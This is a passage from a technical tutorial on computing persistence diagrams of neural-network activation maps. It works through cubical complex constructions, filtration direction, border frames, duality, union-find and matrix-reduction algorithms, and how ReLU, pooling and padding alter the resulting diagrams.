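Most users never choose a construction, because the software has a default. GUDHI, a widely used library for computational topology, originally built its cubical complexes from squares. GUDHI's *New release* notes list the option of building from vertices among the changes made after version 3.7.1. Another change listed there requires Python users to name the arguments when they create a complex, so the code shows the choice: passing an array as `top_dimensional_cells` gives the T-construction. In other packages, the choice is built in. giotto-ai's *Source code for gtda.homology.cubical* shows that the library passes its images to GUDHI as top-dimensional cells, so its users get the T-construction without choosing it.

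Cubical Ripser, a program written specifically for images, originally treated pixels as vertices and gave every larger cell the maximum value among its vertices (Kaji, Sudo and Ahara, 2020, *Cubical Ripser*). The current package offers both constructions, selected with `filtration="V"` or `filtration="T"` (Sudo, Ahara and Kaji, *CubicalRipser*). The V-construction is the default, according to *Cubical Ripser Python binding*. In Oineus, a newer library, the example in *Working with a filtration* sets both the construction and the direction of the threshold explicitly, with `values_on="vertices"` and `negate=False`.

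Two people can therefore run default settings on the same activation map and get different diagrams without either making a mistake. The programs agree when they use the same construction. In *Fast Cubical Persistent Homology on 2D and 3D Images via Union-Find, Pruning*, Le Breton, Szustakowski and Piraud (2026) compared GUDHI, Cubical Ripser and their own program on the V-construction, and describe the outputs as equivalent. Speed is seldom a reason to choose one construction over the other for activation maps. GUDHI's fast code for 2D images covers only the T-construction, but even its slower code took 0.08 seconds on an image of 256 by 256 pixels.

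If the documentation is unclear, the four-pixel grid above works as a test. One finite point, from 0 to 1, means the V-construction, and no finite point means the T-construction. It is safer to look at finite points than to count components, since some libraries leave out the component that never dies. (giotto-tda does so by default.)

Another small test comes from a dispute. Kaji and colleagues compared programs on a 3 by 3 image with a 9 in the centre and zeros around it:

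```
0  0  0
0  9  0
0  0  0
```

Both constructions give one hole, from 0 to 9. A version of another package, the Topology ToolKit, found none. Kaji and colleagues suspected a mistake, but the developer said the result was correct under his definition of persistent homology. Kaji and colleagues accepted that different complexes may give different diagrams, but thought any sensible one should find a long-lived hole here. A user who had run only large photographs through the program would hardly have noticed the difference.

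### Weak responses first or strong responses first

The hole in that last example is a single strong response. Diagrams of activation maps are most often open to misreading on this point, which depends on the direction of the threshold.

A sublevel filtration raises the threshold from the lowest value. The weakest responses enter first, so a component is a basin, a region of low activation surrounded by higher values. An isolated strong response enters last. Until then, it leaves a gap in the lower values around it, which appears in the diagram as a hole that fills when the threshold reaches the peak.

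A superlevel filtration starts at the highest value and moves down. Components are then regions of strong response, and holes are regions of weak response surrounded by strong ones. The maximum and minimum swap in the two formulas, so a cell enters at the lowest value of its corners in the V-construction and at the highest value of the squares containing it in the T-construction.

The map from the first section, with its ring of strong responses and its lesser peak, shows both readings side by side.

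| Part of the map | Superlevel filtration | Sublevel filtration |
|---|---|---|
| Ring, highest value 9 | component from 9, never dies | hole from 0 to 9 |
| Weak centre, value 1 | hole from 6 to 1 | component from 1 to 6 |
| Lesser peak, value 5 | component from 5 to 2 | hole from 2 to 5 |
| Background, value 0 | no feature | component from 0, never dies |

The V- and T-constructions give the same results on this map because no important feature depends on pixels that touch only at a corner. The numbers match across columns, but components and holes are swapped. A paper that used a sublevel filtration and reported many long-lived holes would have found many separate peaks, and possibly no rings. Readers therefore need to know the direction of the filtration to interpret "component" and "hole" as features of the map.

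The superlevel filtration is easier to read for most questions about a filter, because people usually want to know where the filter responds and in how many places. The sublevel filtration suits questions about where the filter does not respond. After ReLU, all the pixels with value 0 enter a sublevel filtration at once, so the number of components at the start is the number of separate inactive regions. Before ReLU, a low value is not necessarily a weak response. A value of −8 enters a sublevel filtration before a value of 0, although it may be the stronger response.

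Image software generally computes the sublevel filtration by default. The quick-start example for Cubical Ripser, for instance, has a ring of low values around a high centre, the reverse of a strong ring in an activation map. Multiplying the map by −1 first gives the superlevel filtration. *Lower Star Image Filtrations*, a tutorial for the scikit-tda Python tools, does this with a photograph of plant cells, which have bright interiors and darker walls. In the negated picture, each interior is a basin that the program can find as a component. The births and deaths also have their signs reversed. The lesser peak in the table would appear as a component born at −5 that dies at −2. Multiplying by −1 again restores 5 and 2, and the lifetime is 3 either way.

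### Strong responses at the border

A hole must be surrounded on all sides, and a cell at the edge of the map has no neighbours on one side. If the 9 in the 3 by 3 example moves from the centre to the middle of the left edge, the eight zeros form a C, which is one piece without a hole. When the 9 enters, it fills the open side of the C and no feature dies. The sublevel diagram then has a single component that never dies, exactly as it would if the map were zero everywhere, so the strongest response in the map does not appear in it.

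This affects many maps, especially small ones. A 28 by 28 map has 108 of its 784 pixels on the border, or 14%. A 7 by 7 map has 24 of 49, so a one-pixel peak would produce no hole at nearly half of the possible positions. A larger region whose heights fall steadily from one summit also produces no hole if the summit is on the edge. If only a lower flank reaches the edge, the hole still appears but has a shorter lifetime. For example, a region with a summit of 9 that meets the edge at a height of 3 gives a hole from 3 to 9 instead of 0 to 9. A strong band of even height that runs from one edge to the opposite edge cuts the low ground in two, so the sublevel diagram shows an extra basin, which dies at the height of the band, but no hole.

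The remedy is to put a frame of extra pixels around the finished map before building the complex. (Padding inside the network's layers is different because it changes the activations.) The frame helps if its value is lower than everything in the map. It then enters the complex first and forms a closed loop around the map, so strong responses at the edge have lower values on every side and show up as holes. Bleile and colleagues prove that a frame higher than everything in the map leaves the sublevel diagram unchanged in either construction. Such a frame enters last, when it can no longer surround anything.

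The low frame also forms a loop, which is a hole from the start and fills only when the highest value in the map enters. In a map with one peak, this hole represents the peak. With several peaks, the loop splits into separate holes as the low ground between them enters, and the original hole becomes the one around the highest peak. In both cases, the hole is born at the value the user chose for the frame. With a peak of 9 and a frame at −100, the diagram contains a hole with a lifetime of 109, most of which comes from the frame value rather than the network. After ReLU, a frame of zeros avoids this problem because 0 already means no response. For the map with a 9 on its left edge, it gives a hole from 0 to 9, the same as for the central peak.

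A frame has a cost as well, because it treats everything beyond the picture as silent. Consider a strong band across the middle of a small map:

```
0  9  0
0  9  0
0  9  0
```

Without a frame, the sublevel filtration has two basins, one of which dies at 9. With a frame of zeros, the basins connect around the ends of the band into one basin, and the band becomes a hole that lasts from 0 to 9. Both descriptions are accurate, but researchers should use the same one for all the maps in a study and state which they used.

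In a superlevel filtration, strong responses at the border form components just as they do elsewhere, so they need no frame. The border can still affect holes. If the edge of a photograph cuts off part of a bicycle wheel, the strong responses along the rim form an open arc, and the weak area inside it is not a hole. A frame of high values would close the arc, but those values would be made-up responses outside the photograph. It seems better to leave the arc open and accept that the cut-off wheel does not count as a ring.

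### How the two directions are related

The exchange of components and holes in the table is an example of duality. The region included at each threshold and the gaps in it determine each other, so the history of one can be read backwards as the history of the other. For images, this duality holds exactly under two conditions, one about corners and one about the border.

The condition about corners requires the two directions to use different constructions, as the earlier pattern of four strong pixels around a weak one shows. If neither strong nor weak pixels connect at corners, the four strong pixels are separate from one another, yet the weak centre is cut off from the weak corners without a closed ring around it. If both connect at corners, the strong pixels form a closed ring, yet the weak centre still connects to the weak corners outside it. Neither can happen in the plane, where a closed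 curve always separates an inside from an outside. Bleile and colleagues therefore use the V-construction for one direction and the T-construction for the other.

The border needs a frame for the reason given above. Garin, Heiss and colleagues (2020), in *Duality in Persistent Homology of Images*, announced the result in a short version, and Bleile and colleagues later set out the full proof with the algorithms. For a flat map I, let I⁺ be the same map with a frame higher than all its values. Then

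component from p to q in the V-sublevel filtration of I ↔ hole from q to p in the T-superlevel filtration of I⁺

hole from p to q in the V-sublevel filtration of I ↔ component from q to p in the T-superlevel filtration of I⁺

The same holds with V and T exchanged. Finite features match, except for the hole that the frame creates. That hole lasts until the lowest value of the map enters, and it corresponds to the one component of I that never dies.

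The second line also explains why border peaks are missing from the sublevel diagram. In I⁺, a border peak touches the frame, which is already present, so it joins the frame's component as soon as it appears. It therefore has no lifetime of its own and no matching hole in the sublevel diagram.

The four-pixel grid is small enough to check by hand. With a frame of twos it becomes

```
2  2  2  2
2  0  1  2
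2  1  0  2
2  2  2  2
```

In the T-superlevel filtration, the frame enters at 2 and surrounds a hole. The two pixels with value 1 enter at 1, touch at the central corner and divide the hole into two, and both halves fill at 0. One hole therefore lasts from 2 to 0 and the other from 1 to 0. The first comes from the frame and is discarded. Reversing the interval of the second gives a component that is born at 0 and dies at 1. Together with the component that is born at 0 and never dies, this matches what the V-construction gave directly.

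These steps turn any program for one construction into a program for the other. One adds the high frame, multiplies by −1, runs the program, discards the frame's hole, exchanges components with holes and births with deaths (reversing the signs), and adds the component that is born at the map's minimum and never dies. Bleile and colleagues had large images in mind. The program cubicle, for example, can process such images without loading the whole file into memory, but it offers only the T-construction. Bleile and colleagues also mention replacing the frame by treating opposite edges of the image as neighbours. That would suit a repeating pattern, but in an activation map it would connect the left side of a photograph to the right.

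For activation maps, duality matters more for interpreting results than for saving computation. If strong regions stay away from the border and no connection depends on pixels that touch only at a corner, the sublevel holes are the same features as the superlevel components, as in the table. Some analyses run the filtration in both directions and treat the two sets of diagrams as separate evidence, but agreement between these holes and components is not independent confirmation. Components in the two directions do carry different information, since superlevel components describe peaks and sublevel components describe basins. Together they contain roughly the same information as the components and holes from a single direction.

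## Computing births and deaths

The rules for when each cell enters are enough to compute a diagram by hand on a small map. This one has three rows and five columns:

```
1  2  1  8  0
2  9  2  8  3
1  2  1  8  4
```

A strong response of 9 sits in a block of weak responses on the left. A ridge of 8s separates the block from a column of weaker values on the right. The calculation below uses the V-construction and a sublevel filtration, so the pixels are vertices, weak responses enter first, and each edge or square enters at the highest value among its corners.

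### One map, threshold by threshold

At 0, the top-right pixel enters and starts the first component. At 1, the four 1s enter. No two of them are neighbours, so each starts its own component, making five in total.

At 2, the four 2s enter, each between two of the 1s. Three of the 2s are enough to join the four 1s into one component, so three components die. The fourth 2 closes a ring around the 9 and creates a hole.

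The 3 and the 4 attach themselves to the component of the 0 and change nothing else. At 8, the ridge enters and connects the block to the right-hand column. The block's component dates from 1 and the column's from 0, so the block's component dies. At 9, the last pixel fills the hole. The full result is

H0: (0, never), (1, 8), (1, 2), (1, 2), (1, 2)

H1: (2, 9)

The Euler characteristic offers a check on the counting. For a flat complex,

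vertices − edges + squares = components − holes

| Threshold | Vertices | Edges | Squares | Components | Holes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 11 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 14 | 18 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 15 | 22 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

At threshold 2, nine vertices minus eight edges equals 1, and two components minus one hole also equals 1. Comparing these differences catches most mistakes, but it would miss one that added both an extra component and an extra hole.

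The basin on the left, which covers eight pixels when it merges, and the hole around a single pixel share the longest finite lifetime, 7. In *MMPersistence*, Hu (2026) also shows that lifetime need not reflect area. He sets random pixels of a picture to the maximum value, and they produce some of the longest lifetimes in the diagram although they cover almost no area. His software offers a different filtration, which shrinks and grows the regions of a thresholded image, so that lifetimes reflect the width of a feature.

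A superlevel filtration, which adds pixels from the highest value to the lowest, gives a different diagram for the same map. Each edge or square enters with its lowest corner. The 9 enters first and starts a component, and the ridge starts a second one at 8. The 4 and the 3 attach to the ridge. At 2, the pixel between the peak and the ridge connects them, and the ridge's component dies because it is younger. The remaining pixels create no lasting holes, because the squares that fill each new loop enter at the same value as the loop.

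H0: (9, never), (8, 2)

H1: none

The peak of 9 is a hole when the map is filtered from low values to high, and a component when it is filtered from high to low. The ridge is also a component in the high-to-low filtration, but it is not a hole in the low-to-high one because it runs from border to border.

### Components by union-find

Programs usually track which pixels belong to the same component with a union-find data structure. Each pixel stores a pointer to a pixel in its component, and following the pointers leads to the root, a single pixel that represents the component. To merge two components, the program points the root of the one born later at the root of the one born earlier. Under the elder rule, the earlier component continues and the later one dies.

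For the V-construction and a sublevel filtration, the whole calculation is short:

```
for each pixel p:
    parent[p] = p

sort the edges by the higher of their two end values
for each edge (p, q), lowest first:
    t = max(value[p], value[q])
    r = find(p);  s = find(q)
    if r == s: skip this edge
    if (value[s], s) < (value[r], r): swap r and s
    if value[s] < t: record the component (value[s], t)
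    parent[s] = r

record the component (lowest value in the map, never)

find(p):
    while parent[p] != p: p = parent[p]
    return p
```

The comparison before the swap puts the pixel with the lower value first and breaks ties by choosing the pixel that comes earlier in the map. The surviving root is therefore always the pixel with the lowest value in its component, and that value is the component's birth. Kaji and colleagues use the same procedure in Cubical Ripser.

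Suppose the program has reached the edges with value 8 in the worked map. It first processes the edge between the top 1 beside the ridge and the top 8, and the 8 joins the block. The next edge links that 8 to the 0 in the corner. Its two ends have different roots, with values 1 and 0. The component whose root has value 1 dies, and the program records (1, 8).

The map has 15 pixels and 22 edges. Joining the pixels into one component takes 14 edges. Each of the other eight connects two pixels that are already in the same component, so it closes a loop, and the program skips it when computing H0.

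Sorting takes most of the computing time. *Localization in the Crowd with Topological Constraints* (Abousamra, Hoai and colleagues, 2020) gives the running time for n pixels as proportional to n log n for sorting plus n α(n) for merging, where α grows so slowly that it is practically constant.

### Holes by reducing a matrix

The general method for finding holes works in any dimension and comes directly from the definition of homology as cycles divided by boundaries. The program lists all cells in order of entry and builds a matrix with a row and a column for each. Each cell's column has a 1 in the row of each of its faces and 0 elsewhere, so an edge's column has two 1s and a square's has four. In the simplest version, the arithmetic uses only 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0, so anything that occurs twice cancels. Otter and colleagues recount that the first algorithm for persistent homology used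 only these coefficients and that a later one allowed others.

The reduction goes through the columns from left to right. In each column it finds the lowest 1, which marks the face that entered last. If an earlier column has its lowest 1 in the same row, the reduction adds that column to the current one and finds the new lowest 1. It repeats this until no earlier column has its lowest 1 in the same row or the current column is empty. If the column is empty, its cell created a feature. Otherwise, its cell ended a feature, and the row of the lowest 1 identifies the cell that created that feature.

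The hole in the worked map ends when the last of the four squares around the 9 enters. Each of these squares has two edges on the ring, which entered at 2, and two edges that connect the 9 to the ring, which enter at 9. Call the connecting edges up, left, right and down, and let them enter in that order. The squares then follow in the order top left, top right, bottom left and bottom right. The first three squares need no reduction, and their latest edges are left, right and down. The fourth has the same latest edge as the third, so the program starts adding columns:

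| Column of the bottom-right square | Ring edges in it | Connecting edges in it | Latest edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 2 | right, down | down |
| After adding bottom left | 4 | left, right | right |
| After adding top right | 6 | up, left | left |
| After adding top left | 8 | none | last edge of the ring |

All the connecting edges have cancelled, and the eight edges of the ring remain. No earlier column ends at the last edge of the ring, so the reduction stops. That edge entered at 2 and the square entered at 9, so the hole is born at 2 and dies at 9, written (2, 9). The reduced column also lists the edges of a loop around the hole, although for larger holes this loop may not be the shortest.

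Meng, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CuPH* that the reduction's worst-case running time grows with the cube of the number of cells. Real images are much easier, but the reduction is still hard to speed up because each column may depend on the ones before it.

### Holes by union-find

For a flat map, a program can find the holes without the matrix by running union-find a second time. The squares are now the points to be joined, and two squares are linked if they share an edge. One extra point represents everything outside the grid and is linked to every square with an edge on the border. The program goes through the edges from the highest value to the lowest and treats the outside as the oldest component.

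In the worked map, the four squares around the 9 appear first and join into one group. At 8, the other four squares appear and immediately join the outside. The group around the 9 stays separate until the edges of the ring appear at 2, when it also joins the outside. The group lasts from 9 down to 2, and reversing this interval gives the hole (2, 9). The method relies on the duality between a region and its gaps.

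Le Breton and colleagues save more time by using each edge only once. Fourteen of the 22 edges have already joined components, so they can be dropped. The remaining eight are exactly enough to connect eight squares and the outside. Glisse says GUDHI's fast code for two-dimensional images works the same way, setting aside the leftover edges in the first round and using them in the second. In three dimensions, this shortcut handles the components and the enclosed cavities, but the loops still require a matrix.

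### Ties and features with no lifetime

Matrix reduction needs the cells in a strict order, but sorting them by their values in the map rarely gives one because some cells tie. Le Breton and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tie. Different pixels can have the same value, like the four 1s in the worked map. An edge or square also ties with the pixel that completes it, because it takes the value of its highest corner. Programs break the first kind of tie by the pixels' positions in the array and the second by always putting faces before the cells they belong to.

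Breaking the ties creates many features that are born and die at the same value. For instance, when one of the 2s enters the worked map, it is a separate component until its first edge, also at 2, joins it to a 1. Of the map's 45 cells, one starts the component that never dies, and the other 44 form 22 pairs. Only five of these pairs have a positive lifetime.

The other 17 pairs have zero lifetime, so they lie on the diagonal of the persistence diagram, and they depend on how the program broke the ties. By convention they do not count, and most programs omit them. Including them would lower the average finite lifetime for this map from 3.4 to 0.8, so it is worth checking whether a program keeps them before calculating an average. Once they are removed, the diagram is the same however the ties are broken.

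Ties are especially common after ReLU because it produces many exact zeros. A channel that does not respond to an image gives a map of all zeros. On a 7 by 7 grid, such a map has 84 edges and 48 joins, but its diagram contains only one component, which never dies.

### How long the calculation takes

A map of H by W pixels has (2H − 1) × (2W − 1) cells, or nearly four per pixel for large maps. A 28 by 28 map has 3,025 cells. The number of maps matters more than the size of each one. A layer with 512 channels, run on 1,000 images, produces 512,000 maps. Separate diagrams for components and holes bring the total to 1,024,000 diagrams, or twice that if the analysis uses both directions.

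Several programs published in 2026 may make the computation much more efficient. The programs by Glisse and by Meng and colleagues compute the diagrams of two-dimensional images on a graphics processor (GPU), which runs thousands of simple operations at once. Wang, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Computation of Persistent Homology for Topological Analysis of Image Data*, do most of the computation on a GPU but reduce the matrix on the ordinary processor, a step that takes about half of the running time. Berger, Fontana and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Cubical Complexes for Efficient Topology-Preservation in Image Data*, make the complex smaller by leaving out the background.

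| Method | Speed-up | Compared with | Sizes tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glisse | 210 to 506 times | GUDHI on one processor core | about 10,800 × 10,800 to 16,384 × 16,384 |
| Wang and colleagues | 53 times on average, 198 at most | Cubical Ripser | 3D volumes, with the largest gain at 512 × 512 × 512 |
| Meng and colleagues | 8 to 160 times | CuMPerLay's GPU code | 64 × 64 to 1,024 × 1,024 |
| Berger and colleagues | 6 to 78 times | the same calculation on the full grid | mainly 3D patches, such as 128 × 128 × 128 |

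Almost all of these inputs are far larger than an activation map, and the GPU's advantage shrinks as inputs get smaller. Wang and colleagues also timed small two-dimensional images filled with random values. At 256 by 256 pixels, their GPU program took 10.7 milliseconds per image when it processed images in batches, while Cubical Ripser took 39.5 milliseconds. At 32 by 32, the GPU program took 2.56 milliseconds and Cubical Ripser took 0.64 on an ordinary processor, because starting the GPU and moving the data takes longer than the calculation itself. At those rates, the 512,000 maps would take about 22 minutes on the GPU and five and a half minutes with Cubical Ripser.

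Glisse gives the same warning about his own program and suggests that a program for many small images should process several in each GPU call. The program by Meng and colleagues does this. It processed 11,319 images of 64 by 64 pixels per second, about twice the 5,258 that Cubical Ripser processed on an ordinary processor. At 224 by 224 pixels, it was 11 times as fast. For activation maps, a GPU may therefore halve the time of a calculation that already takes only minutes.

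The gain also comes with a small loss of accuracy, because Meng and colleagues first round decimal values to 1,024 evenly spaced levels between the lowest and highest value. Each birth and death moves by at most half a level, but a feature whose birth and death round to the same level disappears. If a map's values run from 0 to 20, each level is about 0.02 wide. A single pixel of 200 would make every level ten times as wide.

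The method of Berger and colleagues depends on having a lot of background to discard. They applied it to the outputs of networks that mark organs, vessels or cells in medical images, where values run from 0 to 1 and low values mean foreground. They discard everything above 0.8, which changes the births and deaths of surviving features by at most 0.2 and loses only features with lifetimes of at most 0.2. The speed-up was smallest on the data with smaller patches and more foreground. A map that is mostly zero after ReLU also has a large background, but a 28 by 28 map has only 3,025 cells, so there is little time to save.

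Programs that run on ordinary processors have also become faster. On a random image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the program by Le Breton and colleagues took 0.11 seconds and used 23 megabytes of memory, while Cubical Ripser took 0.34 seconds and used 208 megabytes.

Speed matters more when diagrams are recomputed at every training step than when each is computed once, after training. Wang and colleagues trained a network to outline arteries in lung scans, with a penalty for topological errors. Persistent homology took 87% of the training time with Cubical Ripser and 19% with their own program.

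### The pixels behind a feature

Every birth and death value in a diagram is the value of a particular pixel, often called a critical pixel. Knowing the critical pixels makes it possible to go from a point in the diagram back to a place in the map. For a sublevel filtration in the V-construction, they are:

| Feature | Birth pixel | Death pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Component | the lowest pixel in it | the higher end of the edge that joins it to an older one |
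| Hole | the higher end of the edge that closes the loop | the highest corner of the square that fills it |

The union-find program above already has this information. When it records a component, the birth pixel is the root s, and the death pixel is whichever of p and q has the higher value. The second round of union-find gives the pixels for holes in the same way. In the worked map, the hole is born at one of the 2s and dies at the 9.

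In a superlevel filtration, "lowest" and "highest" are swapped. The birth pixel of a component is its peak, and its death pixel is the saddle, the lowest point on the route to an older peak that descends least. For the ridge in the worked map, the saddle is the 2 that separates it from the 9.

Some programs return only the birth and death values. One can then search the map for a pixel with the right value, but this fails when several pixels share that value. Glisse recommends changing the program to return positions in the array, from which the values are easy to look up.

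Abousamra and colleagues use critical pixels to train a network that locates people in photographs of crowds. The network outputs a map that should have one peak per person. In a patch with four people, their method finds the four peaks with the longest lifetimes, raises them and lowers their saddles. It lowers any other peaks and raises their saddles. A peak's lifetime is the difference between the pixel values at the peak and its saddle, so the correction applies directly to only those two pixels. Critical pixels can be found the same way in a hidden channel, although a hidden channel has no known positions to train against.

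They also state that the critical pixels stay where they are only as long as the order of the pixel values does not change. A small change to the worked map can violate this condition. If the program breaks ties from the top left, the component (1, 8) is born at the top-left pixel of the block. Lowering the 1 at the opposite corner to 0.99 makes that corner the lowest pixel. The lifetime changes only from 7 to 7.01, but the birth pixel moves two rows down and two columns across. On a 7 by 7 map of a photograph 224 pixels wide, two columns correspond to 64 pixels in the photograph.

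Lifetimes are stable, because shifting every value by at most ε moves births and deaths by at most ε, although very short-lived features may appear or vanish. But people usually want to know where an important feature is, and its location has no such guarantee. Bendich, Bubenik and Wagner (2015) consider this a basic dilemma of the field in *Stabilizing the unstable output of persistent homology computations*.

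Their remedy is to add a little random noise to the input, repeat the calculation many times and count how often the birth falls within a chosen region. They tried it on a study of brain arteries that had used the height of each artery as the filtration. In that study, the 28th-longest lifetime was almost the best predictor of age among the sets of lifetimes tested, so the feature's location in the brain was of interest. For one person, they found the birth point and drew a ball around it. In 1,000 repetitions with noise, the birth point stayed inside the ball only 47% of the time. The original data alone would have given one location, with no sign of this uncertainty.

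The same procedure works for activation maps. With small, independent noise on every pixel of the worked map, each of the four 1s is the lowest about a quarter of the time, so no single pixel is a reliable birth location for the component (1, 8). The left-hand block is reliable, because the birth always falls within it. The hole's death pixel is more stable. The 9 is the only pixel inside the ring, so it remains the death pixel as long as every value changes by less than 3.5.

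## Choosing the layer and preparing the map

A convolutional layer applies its filters to produce maps, adds a constant called the bias to each map, often rescales the result and then usually applies ReLU. Pooling may then shrink the maps. A researcher can save a map after any of these steps, and the diagram may differ each time, even for the same picture and filter. Most of these differences follow from arithmetic, though they are easy to mistake for something the network has learned.

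### ReLU, bias and scale

ReLU replaces each value f with max(f, 0). At threshold t, a sublevel filtration keeps the cells with f ≤ t. If t is 0 or higher, max(f, 0) ≤ t is true exactly when f ≤ t, so the shape is the same with or without ReLU. If t is negative, the shape after ReLU is empty. The filtration therefore begins at 0, with everything that had entered by then. Features born below 0 now start at 0, and features that had died by 0 vanish:

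(b, d) → (max(b, 0), max(d, 0))

Subtracting 3 from the map of the previous section gives an example with negative values:

```
before ReLU             after ReLU
-2  -1  -2   5  -3      0  0  0  5  0
-1   6  -1   5   0      0  6  0  5  0
-2  -1  -2   5   1      0  0  0  5  1
```

Before ReLU, the components are (−3, never), (−2, 5) and three copies of (−2, −1), and the hole is (−1, 6). The rule turns these into

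H0: (0, never), (0, 5)

H1: (0, 6)

Counting directly on the right-hand map gives the same result. The zeros form two regions, the ridge joins them at 5, and the hole around the peak fills at 6. The three short-lived components no longer appear.

The same formula holds for a superlevel filtration, where the ridge is a component that is born at 5 and dies at −1 before ReLU, or at 0 after it. Researchers can calculate the post-ReLU diagram from a saved pre-ReLU diagram, but not the reverse.

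The argument works for any function g that never decreases, such as a sigmoid or tanh, and each point (b, d) moves to (g(b), g(d)). It fails for GELU, which many transformers use instead of ReLU, because GELU falls to about −0.17 at an input of −0.75 before rising. Adjacent inputs of −4, −0.75 and 0 form a slope, but their outputs are about 0, −0.17 and 0, so GELU creates a basin.

Adding a bias alone shifts all births and deaths by the same amount, so the lifetimes don't change. When ReLU follows, the bias determines which features survive. The map in the worked example has five finite features (four components and a hole). A bias of −1 keeps all five at full length, a bias of −3 keeps two, and a bias of −9 leaves a map of zeros.

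Multiplying a map by a positive number multiplies every birth, death and lifetime by that number. Multiplying by a negative number also swaps the sublevel and superlevel filtrations. This can happen in batch normalisation, a common step between the filter and ReLU, which after training applies a fixed scale and shift to each channel, because the scale can be negative. Layer normalisation, which is usual in transformers, uses a different scale at each position, so its effect on a channel's diagram follows no simple rule.

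The scale of a channel is also partly arbitrary. Suppose we multiply a filter's weights and bias by 10 and divide the next layer's weights for that channel by 10. If only a ReLU lies between them, the two changes cancel, and the network gives the same output for every image. But every lifetime in the channel is now ten times as long, so equal lifetimes in different channels may not mean the same thing.

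Turkeš, Nys and colleagues (2021), in *Noise robustness of persistent homology on greyscale images, across filtrations and signatures*, measured several such changes on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. One test subtracted 50 from every pixel and set negative results to zero, which is the same as applying a bias of −50 followed by ReLU. With strong pixels entering first, the hole diagrams moved by 22.2 on average and the component diagrams by 1.6, in a distance that combines the shifts of all the points. The ReLU rule explains the difference. The inside of a handwritten 0 is blank, so its hole still dies at 0, but the hole is born 50 lower, which shortens its lifetime by 50. Most digits, by contrast, are a single component, which never dies.

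Changing the brightness or contrast of an image can change its diagrams, even though a person would still read the same digit. Halving all the pixel values moved the hole diagrams by 52.9. With some ways of summarising the diagrams, a classifier trained on the original diagrams lost at least 35% of its accuracy under such changes.

### Pooling, striding and resizing

Max pooling replaces each small window of a map with its highest value. A pooled cell is at least t exactly when its window contains a cell of at least t, so strong regions get wider relative to the gaps between them. On the original worked map, a window of 2 by 2 that moves one cell at a time gives

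```
9  9  8  8
9  9  8  8
```

The peak and the ridge have merged, and no finite feature is left whether the threshold is raised or lowered. *Generalized Persistence for Equivariant Operators in Machine Learning* (2023), which proposes a pooling layer based on persistence, remarks that max pooling can miss abrupt changes. The narrow valley between the peak and the ridge is one such change. Max pooling can also add a feature by closing a small gap in an arc of strong responses, which turns the arc into a ring.

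The window more often moves two cells at a time, and then the result depends on how the pattern lines up with the windows:

```
0  5  0  0  5  0   →   5  0  5
5  0  0  5  0  0   →   5  5  0
```

The second row is the first moved one cell to the left, so both have two peaks the same distance apart. Pooling leaves two separate peaks in the first row but only one in the second.

A convolution with a stride of 2 computes only every second row and column, which is like computing the full map and discarding the rest. Starting from the top left, the worked map becomes

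```
1  1  0
1  1  4
```

which has no finite features. Starting from the second row and second column leaves just the 9 and an 8. A peak of a single cell survives in only one of the four possible alignments.

People often enlarge a map from a deep layer to lay it over the photograph. Nearest-neighbour enlargement does not change the persistence diagram in either construction, because it only repeats rows and columns. Each copied cell has the same value as the cell beside it, so it enters the filtration at the same time and adds no feature with a positive lifetime. Cells that met only at a corner still meet only at a corner.

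Bilinear enlargement fills the new cells with weighted averages of the old ones. The four-pixel test grid, with zeros on one diagonal and ones on the other, can become

```
0    0.5  1
0.5  0.5  0.5
1    0.5  0
```

After enlargement, the test grid's component from 0 to 1 in the V-construction dies at 0.5 instead. The T-construction, which had no finite feature, gains a component from 0 to 0.5. Some software also places all the new cells between the centres of the old ones, which lowers peaks. Doubling a map this way turns an isolated peak of 4 into a block of four cells of 2.25 each. It is safer to compute the diagram on the original grid and enlarge the map only for display.

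### How deep to go

Deep layers are attractive because their channels can respond to whole objects or parts, but their maps are small. The main stages of ResNet-50 produce maps of the four sizes below.

| Map size | Most components, V | Most components, T | Most holes, V | Most holes, T | Components in random noise, V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 × 56 | 1,568 | 784 | 729 | 1,458 | 639 |
| 28 × 28 | 392 | 196 | 169 | 338 | 163 |
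| 14 × 14 | 98 | 49 | 36 | 72 | 42 |
| 7 × 7 | 25 | 16 | 9 | 13 | 11 |

The limits for holes follow from the duality that Bleile and colleagues proved. A hole cannot open onto the border, so the limit for holes in one construction equals the limit for components in the other, on a grid without its outermost ring of cells. The last column gives the average for maps of independent random values. In these maps, the probability that a cell is lower than all its neighbours, and so starts a component, is 1/5 for an inner cell, 1/4 on an edge and 1/3 in a corner.

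If the average number of components falls from 160 to 40 between the second and third map sizes, the network may not have simplified anything, since random noise would give almost the same figures. Comparing layers requires a baseline for each map size, such as random values or an untrained network. On a 7 by 7 map, the number of components in noise is also close to the maximum possible, so the count provides very little information. Maps of 14 by 14 or larger are better for studying the shape of a region, such as whether it is a ring.

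Early layers have large activation maps, but these maps still resemble the input image. In *Convolutional Persistence Transforms*, Solomon and Bendich (2022) passed images through filters and computed persistence diagrams of the results, which is similar to analyzing a network's first layer. Random filters worked well in their classification tests, even with each diagram reduced to the sum of its lifetimes. An informative diagram from an early layer is therefore not evidence of training.

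### Features that come from padding

Most convolutional layers surround the incoming maps with zeros before applying a filter, so that the output keeps its size. This can create features from a blank picture. Suppose the incoming map is 5 by 5 with a 1 in every cell, and the filter has nine weights of 1. In the middle the filter covers nine 1s, but part of it lies on the zeros at the edges and corners:

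```
4  6  6  6  4
6  9  9  9  6
6  9  9  9  6
6  9  9  9  6
4  6  6  6  4
```

The sublevel diagram has one component that never dies, three components that last from 4 to 6, and a hole that lasts from 6 to 9. With negative weights and a suitable bias, the border would instead become a ring of strong responses around a weak centre.

Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, traced a traffic-light detector's failure to this effect. The detector gave a clearly visible light a score of only 7%, but detected it when they moved the image slightly up or down. The average maps of a late layer contained lines that matched nothing in the road scenes. To isolate the cause, they fed the network an image of zeros. The first layer's average map was constant. The second layer's had a different value along its border, because biases had made the incoming maps non-zero, so they now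 differed from the padding. In later layers the border effects became thicker and spread inwards.

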